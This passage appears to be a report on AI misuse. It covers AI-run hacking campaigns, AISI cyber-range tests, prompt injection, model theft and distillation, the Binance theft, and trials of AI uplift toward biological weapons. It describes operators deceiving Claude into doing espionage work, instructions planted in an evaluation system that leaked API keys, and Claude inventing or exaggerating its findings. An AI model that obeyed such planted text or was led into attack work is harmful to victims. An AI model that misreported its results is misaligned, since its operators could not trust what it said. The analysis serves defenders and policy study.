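Cheap labour also changes which attacks are profitable. Suppose one attempt in 20 on a dental practice succeeds, and a success brings in $10,000. Each attempt then brings in $500 on average. A criminal who has to pay a skilled hacker $2,000 per attempt has no financial reason to attack dentists. If an agent can do the same work for $100, each attempt makes an average profit of $400, and the criminal can make thousands of them. Practices that were once too small to be worth attacking become targets, even though the attack is no more sophisticated than before.

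Anthropic found a similar pattern in 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI to carry out an attack rather than for their technical skill. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The data cover only users Anthropic caught, and those it missed may work differently.

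### A spying campaign run mostly by an agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them, and concluded that the Chinese state had sponsored the group (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

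People chose the targets, when to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of breaking in and finding data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. The group got Claude to cooperate by deceiving it about the purpose of the work.

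Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But a password is easy to check by trying it. Hackers can tolerate an unreliable assistant better than researchers can, as long as the failed logins do not alert the victim.

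Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. He told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people did this (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The figure of 80 to 90% therefore has the same weakness as OpenAI's count of agent-workdays, since both measure how much work the agent did but not how important that work was.

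Several security experts doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that an intruder leaves behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that another organisation that finds the same traces can infer that the same campaign hit it too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, or how often people had to step in. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing, and Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get much more out of these models than everyone else does.

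The critics are right that outsiders could not check the percentage. Beaumont also complained that the group's methods were all off-the-shelf, and Anthropic itself reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. But this supports Anthropic's main point as much as it weakens it, because if such tools are enough, a spy agency can expand its operations without hiring more inventive hackers. The use of ordinary methods also helps defenders somewhat, because existing security software already recognises many of them.

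### The attackers of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes spies, criminals and activists working in the same way. The table lists four of the report's cases.

| Attacker | Targets | Work done by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries and drone companies | Ran much of the operation and rewrote malware that security software had detected |
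| Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group | Software suppliers and their customers, among others | Did nearly all the work in one theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Searched security products and network devices for unknown flaws, with more than a dozen possible finds in one month |
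| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Examined targets and code in a campaign that took about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It also warns that investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was responsible.

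The Russian case is especially worrying for defenders. Attackers used to lose time writing new malware when a security company learned to recognise the old version. If agents write the replacement automatically, detection no longer slows attackers down much. Anthropic says that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, replace detected malware faster than defenders can respond.

Anthropic reported its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they show what some attackers can do but not how many are doing it. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no overall figures for misuse. He adds that it published indicators of compromise, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint from the year before, and that its report analyzes cases in more detail than OpenAI's similar reports.

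None of the hackers in these cases used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says its safeguards make those models much less useful for harmful hacking. That may be right, but the cases also show how much attackers can do with weaker models.

In September, Google published a case in which an attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login details in under six hours. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *Was AI used in the record 8.4 trillion won withdrawal?*, cites it as evidence that attacks are getting faster. A company that reviews its security alerts each morning might not notice such an attack until it was over.

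### How AISI measures hacking ability

Threat reports cover only what attackers tried and a company noticed. AISI tests the models directly, using both short tasks and simulated networks.

AISI estimates how long each of the short tasks would take a human expert. It then works out a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a horizon of 16 minutes succeeds at four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A model with a longer horizon can do more before it needs help.

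In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend. AISI warns that the curve is not a forecast. It also limited how much text each model could process, so an attacker willing to pay for more might get better results.

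An attack needs many steps that fit together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in. The lack of a planted weakness makes it more realistic, because an agent attacking a real network has no guarantee that a way in exists.

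GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The result is strong evidence that agents can link many steps into a whole attack. It is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do today, because AISI had switched off safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Those safeguards may not protect people for long, since AISI estimated in summer 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months. A network's owner could also use the same models to find and close the routes in, but Zero Energy does not measure whether the owner would do so before an attacker got through.

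### Hijacking an agent through what it reads

Attackers can sometimes hijack a victim's agent instead of using their own. One way is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, so it may mistake that material for instructions.

Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking companies planted instructions in a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations. The system revealed its API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. The criminal then used the victim's account to run further attacks, so the victim paid for the computing and the activity appeared to come from the victim. Someone then used the same computers to try similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in about four days.

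False data can mislead an agent without giving it any orders. Suppose a seed company asks an agent which type of wheat best resists a disease, and a competitor has uploaded invented trial results to a public database. The agent may recommend the wrong wheat. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing, because the file contains only numbers. To catch the fraud, the agent would have to compare the results with independent trials, and there may not be any.

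Lee advises limiting what an agent can do if hidden instructions fool it, since telling it to ignore outsiders is not enough. For example, a company can let an assistant read records but not change them, or write emails but not send them. This works well for an assistant with one narrow job, but less well for an automated researcher, which needs broad access.

### Stealing the model itself

A stolen key lets a thief use a model only through the developer's service, where the developer can watch the requests, apply its safeguards and cancel the key. Someone who stole the model's files could run it privately, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and use it indefinitely. Running a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware, so governments and rich criminal groups would gain most from stealing the files.

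The criminal who attacked the AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic reports that the stolen keys belonged to customers and that the criminal never got into the company's own systems. The attempts are evidence that criminals now want unreleased models. Christiano fears that a determined government could steal a developer's files, and the criminal's failure does not show that a developer could prevent that.

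A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of doing this with Claude since February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In the largest case, operators that Anthropic links to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Distillation is slower than stealing the model's files and produces only an imitation.

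### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's digital wallet team downloaded a tampered programming tool. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had been trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, and interviewed him for a post at a fake company. The coding test they gave him contained malware.

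On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two more developers. Nine days later, they used stolen login details to start emptying the wallets. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

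Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the victim's AI tool was new in the Binance hack. The fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords were all familiar, and "none of it required a model," he told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more weight on the attackers' AI. He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*).

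Both men could be right, because AI may help many thieves even if these ones could have managed without it. Segal's argument shows that the thieves did not need AI of their own, but Landymore raises the possibility that they used it to make the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust, though nobody has established this.

It is also unclear how much the internal tool helped the attackers. They had already compromised two engineers' computers without it and might have reached the rest another way. Still, any company that connects an AI tool to many employees' systems should expect an intruder to try to use it. Segal's advice, which would have worked before AI, is to have people run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual computer and to promise not to punish employees who report that they ran something suspicious while looking for another job.

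### Are repairs keeping up?

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The number of exploited flaws has doubled because the total number of flaws has doubled while the share exploited has stayed the same. At a rate of 1.4%, for example, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws, but 1,400 of 100,000. Defenders need more resources to handle the increase.

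The steady share of flaws that are exploited also suggests that attackers are keeping up. If AI were mainly finding obscure flaws of no use to criminals, the share should have fallen. The figure for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the latest flaws. But a count of exploited flaws does not measure how many people were harmed, since one flaw in a popular program can do more harm than hundreds in programs that hardly anyone uses.

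Maintainers are fixing flaws more slowly than AI models find them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models and counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's own late-November figures show 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws, or about 12%.

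An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

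SC Media UK found in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Defenders did well in those first days. They found the flaws first, and large organisations restricted their own websites in response to the threat. A flaw in a less famous program would get less attention, and a small shop may have nobody to install the fix.

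Agents can also help defenders by proving that a program does not contain a certain kind of flaw. Ordinary testing tries only some of the possible inputs and can miss one that triggers the flaw, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input within its stated limits, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

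The proofs are the best reason to expect that agents will eventually favour defenders, because a finished proof is of little use to an attacker, while a list of flaws can help either side. For now, the proofs hold only within narrow limits. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only if the programs do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. A proof about software also would not have stopped Binance's engineer from trusting a fake employer.

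On present evidence, agents help attackers more than defenders wherever defenders are slow to write or install patches, or where attackers can get in by deceiving people. Defenders do better when they control their own code and have staff ready to fix it. Most organisations depend on software that someone else wrote, so attackers probably have the advantage for now.

### Measuring which side is winning

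Counts of flaws cannot show whether agents help attackers more than defenders, because the aim of defence is to prevent harm. Insurers and police forces could publish the number of successful break-ins each year, with the losses and the size of each victim. If cheap labour is the main danger, small organisations should suffer a growing share of the attacks. Losses should fall if defenders are gaining, even while attempts rise.

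AI companies could help by publishing the total number of misuse cases they find, as well as describing the striking ones. They would have to count cases the same way each year and report how many accounts they examined, since a company that searches more thoroughly will find more misuse. After a major attack, independent investigators could answer Easterly's questions about which steps AI carried out and how often people intervened. They should ask the same questions about the victim's AI tools.

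AISI could also have one agent attack a network in a cyber range while another, using the same model and budget, tries to protect it. Testers could repeat the contest with stronger models on both sides. If attackers won less often as the models improved, agents would favour defence, at least on that network. The defending agent should sometimes have to wait two weeks before installing a repair, because many real defenders do.

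## How much AI helps people towards biological weapons

An AI agent can attack a network from anywhere, but making a biological weapon takes physical work. Somebody has to obtain materials and make something dangerous in a laboratory without getting infected or caught, and a chatbot can't do any of that. It may still help by explaining what to do and what went wrong. To measure how much this helps, researchers have tested models with exam questions, run trials with volunteers and studied what real users ask for.

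### What uplift measures

Trials usually express uplift as a ratio. If 20 in 100 people finish a task with AI and 10 in 100 similar people finish it with only the internet, the uplift is 2. An uplift of 1 means AI made no difference, and a figure below 1 means people did worse with it.

The measured effect of AI depends on what it is compared with. Most trials compare it with the internet, but a company could compare each new model with the one before. If each of five generations made people 30% more likely to succeed than the last, no single increase would look alarming, but people using the fifth model would be 3.7 times as likely to succeed as they would be without AI. OpenAI avoids this problem by always comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

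Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe the broad stages between an idea and a weapon. A person gathers information, chooses a design, obtains materials, makes and tests the weapon, produces more of it and releases it. Failure at any stage can end the project, so a trial of one stage can't measure the overall danger.

For example, suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of getting through each of four stages, which gives an overall chance of success of 0.16% (0.2⁴). If AI raises the chance at the planning stage to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.64%. A trained technician might also have a 20% chance at planning, but an 80% chance at each of the other stages. The same help with planning would raise the technician's overall chance from about 10% to about 41%. The uplift is fourfold in both cases, but only the technician's chance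 of success becomes high enough to cause serious concern.

### Models beat experts in written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test covers things that go wrong in virus research. Each question comes with several statements, and a candidate must pick all the true ones and no false ones. With five statements, a guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Chan and colleagues report that virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%, and the best model scored 43.8%. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, did better than 94% of the experts.

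The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not use AI or ask colleagues. In a laboratory, they could also have examined the experiment and tried again. Each question's writer had already decided which facts mattered, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask.

Newer models do even better on biology questions, but the UK's AISI found that they struggled to complete one design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026). The agents in the CRUX study had a similar weakness, as they handled small steps well but the whole project badly. The EconoTimes article also reports that Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned that month that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

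### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence about practical work comes from a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

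The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

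Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the uplift was 0.79. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the uplift would have been 1.18, and AI would have seemed to help people rather than slightly hinder them. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the results, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

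Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result,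 but it suggests that AI gave beginners a modest advantage in mid-2025 and that a very large one was unlikely.

The participants with AI thought less of it by the end than they had in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

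The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt to make a biological weapon. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

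### Beginners at a computer

Beginners gain much more from AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer than on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people worked on problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

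People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and beginners with AI beat them on three.

The models often scored higher on their own than the beginners who used them. This suggests that more skilled users could get better results from the models. It also makes the fourfold figure less alarming, because a beginner could do well on these tests by passing on a model's answer but could not do laboratory work that way.

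Earlier trials of planning found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave people at most a slight advantage over internet access, too small to distinguish from chance. In a RAND exercise, researchers found no sign that teams with AI produced more workable attack plans than teams without it. Models have improved since, but these trials also set different tasks, so their results can't be combined into a trend.

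In its 2026 trials of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested people with far more training, asking 33 doctoral-level biologists to plan work for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 64% on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. AI can therefore help experts too, at least with planning, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

### Did the beginners lack skill or good advice?

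Sceptics can point out that models outscore virologists on written tests and make beginners four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but give almost no advantage in the laboratory. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily get from written instructions. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed the wider research, also conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that tacit knowledge remains a substantial barrier.

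A second look at the laboratory trial weakens this explanation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND studied the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, in which people first had to choose the right materials and then use them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report how many people got through each step:

| Step | Original count | SecureBio and RAND's count |
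|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 12 |

Of the 44 people originally counted as failing despite having the right materials, 27 had no chance of succeeding because they used the wrong materials or the wrong method. Many of the 44 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. The original count did not account for this, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main problem. Of the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

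The models had often given bad advice about that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

The 41% may overstate how often people would succeed with correct advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Even with the right materials and method, 17 of the 29 failed. The new analysis shows that bad advice was part of the problem, but a model that gives perfect advice would not fix the rest.

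Other SecureBio researchers attack the sceptical case more directly. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue as follows:

1. "Tacit knowledge" covers both basic laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, and expert judgement, which takes years.
2. The simplest route to misusing biology requires only the basic skills.

Therefore, a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection.

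They support the first step by pointing out how many people have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some of them still at school, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. The Active Site trial also gives them some support, because more than half of the beginners without AI managed to keep cells alive, which experts had expected them to struggle to do without a teacher.

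But only five of those 76 people completed all the core tasks. Someone who can learn each skill may still be unable to use several of them correctly in a row. Most biology students also have teachers, who can correct mistakes early. Whether the second step is true depends on the details of particular weapons, which researchers have good reason not to publish, so outsiders have to rely on experts' judgement.

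If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are common, the concern is people who already have those skills but lack expert judgement. An expert's main advantage is knowing what to do when an experiment fails for a reason that isn't in any manual, and the questions in the virology test are about problems in the laboratory. Anthropic has described advanced AI as a possible source of tacit knowledge that could help with difficulties as they arise. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, but a trial with beginners can't test this suggestion.

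The evidence against the sceptics also comes from a fairly small group of people. SecureBio's staff wrote the reply about tacit knowledge, helped to reanalyse the trial and contributed to the computer study. They may well be right, but the three pieces of work are not independent of each other.

### Why developers added safeguards before they had proof

Developers had to decide what to do before these 2026 results existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology for a similar reason, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm.

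Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's own trials, people with AI did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the stricter rating. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

The companies only had to show that they could not be sure their models were safe, not that the models were dangerous. This rule is sensible because wrongly treating a model as safe could kill thousands of people, whereas too much caution would inconvenience some biologists. But a capable model will nearly always trigger the rule, because small trials can rarely exclude a large effect. Even Active Site's trial, with 153 participants, could not exclude an uplift of 2.6.

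Anthropic now worries about skilled researchers as well as beginners. It says its 2025 models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so it mainly tried to stop beginners from recreating known weapons. It can no longer say the same of its current models, so it released Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology questions, including some that legitimate scientists would ask.

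### Five cases that Anthropic disrupted

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for work that could support a biological weapons programme. As far as it knew, no company had published such evidence before. Two cases involved gain-of-function research, which changes an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property.

| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | How far the safeguards limited it |
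|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on a mosquito-borne virus, planned for a military institute | Help with a grant application, and later with editing | They blocked the application, but Claude later helped with editing |
| Gain-of-function work on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Help with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | They confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
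| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application, which Claude drafted in about an hour | They allowed it, partly because the work focused on weakening a virus |
| Animal venoms, with medical aims | Help building a catalogue of venoms and a system for improving them | They mostly did not interfere |
| Toxins and a viral protein, for a national programme | Help with redesigning them on a computer, and with progress reports | They mostly did not interfere |

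The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Much of their work could help develop vaccines or painkillers. The work was more worrying because they hid their locations to get round Anthropic's ban on use in certain regions, and because one told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people running the service behind the first case were back within days.

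Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence of significant dual-use research by users linked to states that concern it, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in such states and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

Outsiders mostly accepted this reading. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, said they supported concerns about covert use of advanced AI by bad actors, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, writes in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss the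 findings nor overreact to them. He considers the risks manageable as long as safeguards keep improving. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to the same New York Times article.

The cases provide very little evidence about how much AI helps beginners. These users needed AI much less than a beginner would, because they already had training and, in some cases, apparently access to dangerous viruses. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help in the bird flu case. But even slight help could matter to a state laboratory that already has everything else it needs. The cases also come from one company, which chose the most notable ones and withheld the details others would need to check its judgement.

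A large project needs many people who could object to it, but they can do so only if they know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI model that sees only one harmless-looking part of a project can't object to its purpose either.

### What experts believe

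The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that 70% believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts worried most about less skilled people and states, and about diseases that could cause a pandemic.

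This is a survey of opinion, so it can't settle a question that the trials leave open. The 70% includes people who think AI is already increasing the risk and people who only expect it to do so soon. "Meaningfully" could mean anything from a slight rise in a tiny risk to a new and urgent danger. The answers do show that worry about biological weapons extends well beyond AI companies.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently think that much of the risk does not depend on how well beginners do in a laboratory. These forecasters had overestimated how many participants would finish the original trial, so their figure is a rough guide at best.

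### A trial that would settle more

The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with the strongest current models, again using harmless materials. The trial should include beginners and also people with a year or two of university biology, who may gain the most. Participants should do the tasks as one continuous project, so that an early mistake affects all the later steps. The researchers should also record whether each failure began with bad advice, a misunderstanding or clumsy work.

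The trial would need more successes to reliably detect an effect of AI. If 6.6% of people finish without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If people had more time and 30% finished without AI, about 40 in each group would be enough. Extra weeks in the laboratory may therefore be cheaper than hundreds of extra volunteers.

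A third group could use last year's models, to show how much the newest ones add. If people with some training did no better with the newest models than with the internet alone, and many in both groups finished, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If those using the newest models finished several times as often as those using only the internet, tacit knowledge would no longer be a good reason for reassurance, at least about the laboratory stages the trial covered.

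## What changes when AI also runs the laboratory

In one task of the Active Site trial, 17 of the 29 beginners with AI who had the right materials and method still failed. Robots rarely miscount or mix up tubes, so some of the 17 might have succeeded if a robot had done the handling. AI models have begun to direct such robots, and a few companies let customers use automated laboratories remotely. If people no longer need practical skill to do an experiment, the need for tacit knowledge will protect the public much less.

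### Design, build, test, learn

Much of modern biology is a loop of designing, building, testing and learning. To improve a washing powder, for example, a biologist might design an enzyme on a computer, build it, test it on a stained shirt and use the result to design the next one. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who studies biosecurity, writes in Asia Times that AI and automated laboratories can test thousands of variations in days, where a human team would need months or years. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* describes a plan to automate the whole loop. One AI agent would design, one would build with robots, one would interpret the data, and one would coordinate the others.

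Laboratory robots have followed fixed scripts for decades. In an autonomous laboratory, software also decides what to try next, so it has to detect when an experiment has gone wrong, which is hard in biology. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns that contamination or mixed-up samples can ruin a well-planned experiment without being noticed, and an agent that learns from a contaminated sample will base its next design on a false result.

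Apparent successes need checking too. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

### GPT-5 directs a laboratory in Boston

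OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory to look for the cheapest way to make a harmless, standard test protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients, robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory mixed and measured them, and software sent the results back to GPT-5 for the next round. The project tested 29,527 mixtures in six months and cut the protein's cost to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett calls the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

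The detailed account by Smith and colleagues shows that staff did more than prepare, load and unload materials, though the paper describes this as most of their work. Staff adjusted the ingredients when the early results varied too much, and bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested. Partway through, they themselves improved two of the main ingredients, and gave GPT-5 internet access and a copy of the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped after these changes, so GPT-5 should not get credit for the whole saving. The $422 figure also comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes.

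### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *AI-native scientific laboratory AutoDNA unveiled* (Jiang Qingling, 2026) explains that different agents search the literature, choose chemicals, plan the experiment, write code for the instruments and analyse the results, then revise the plan. The developers gave the agents a plain-language description of what each instrument can do, so the agents can combine instruments without a person arranging every experiment in advance.

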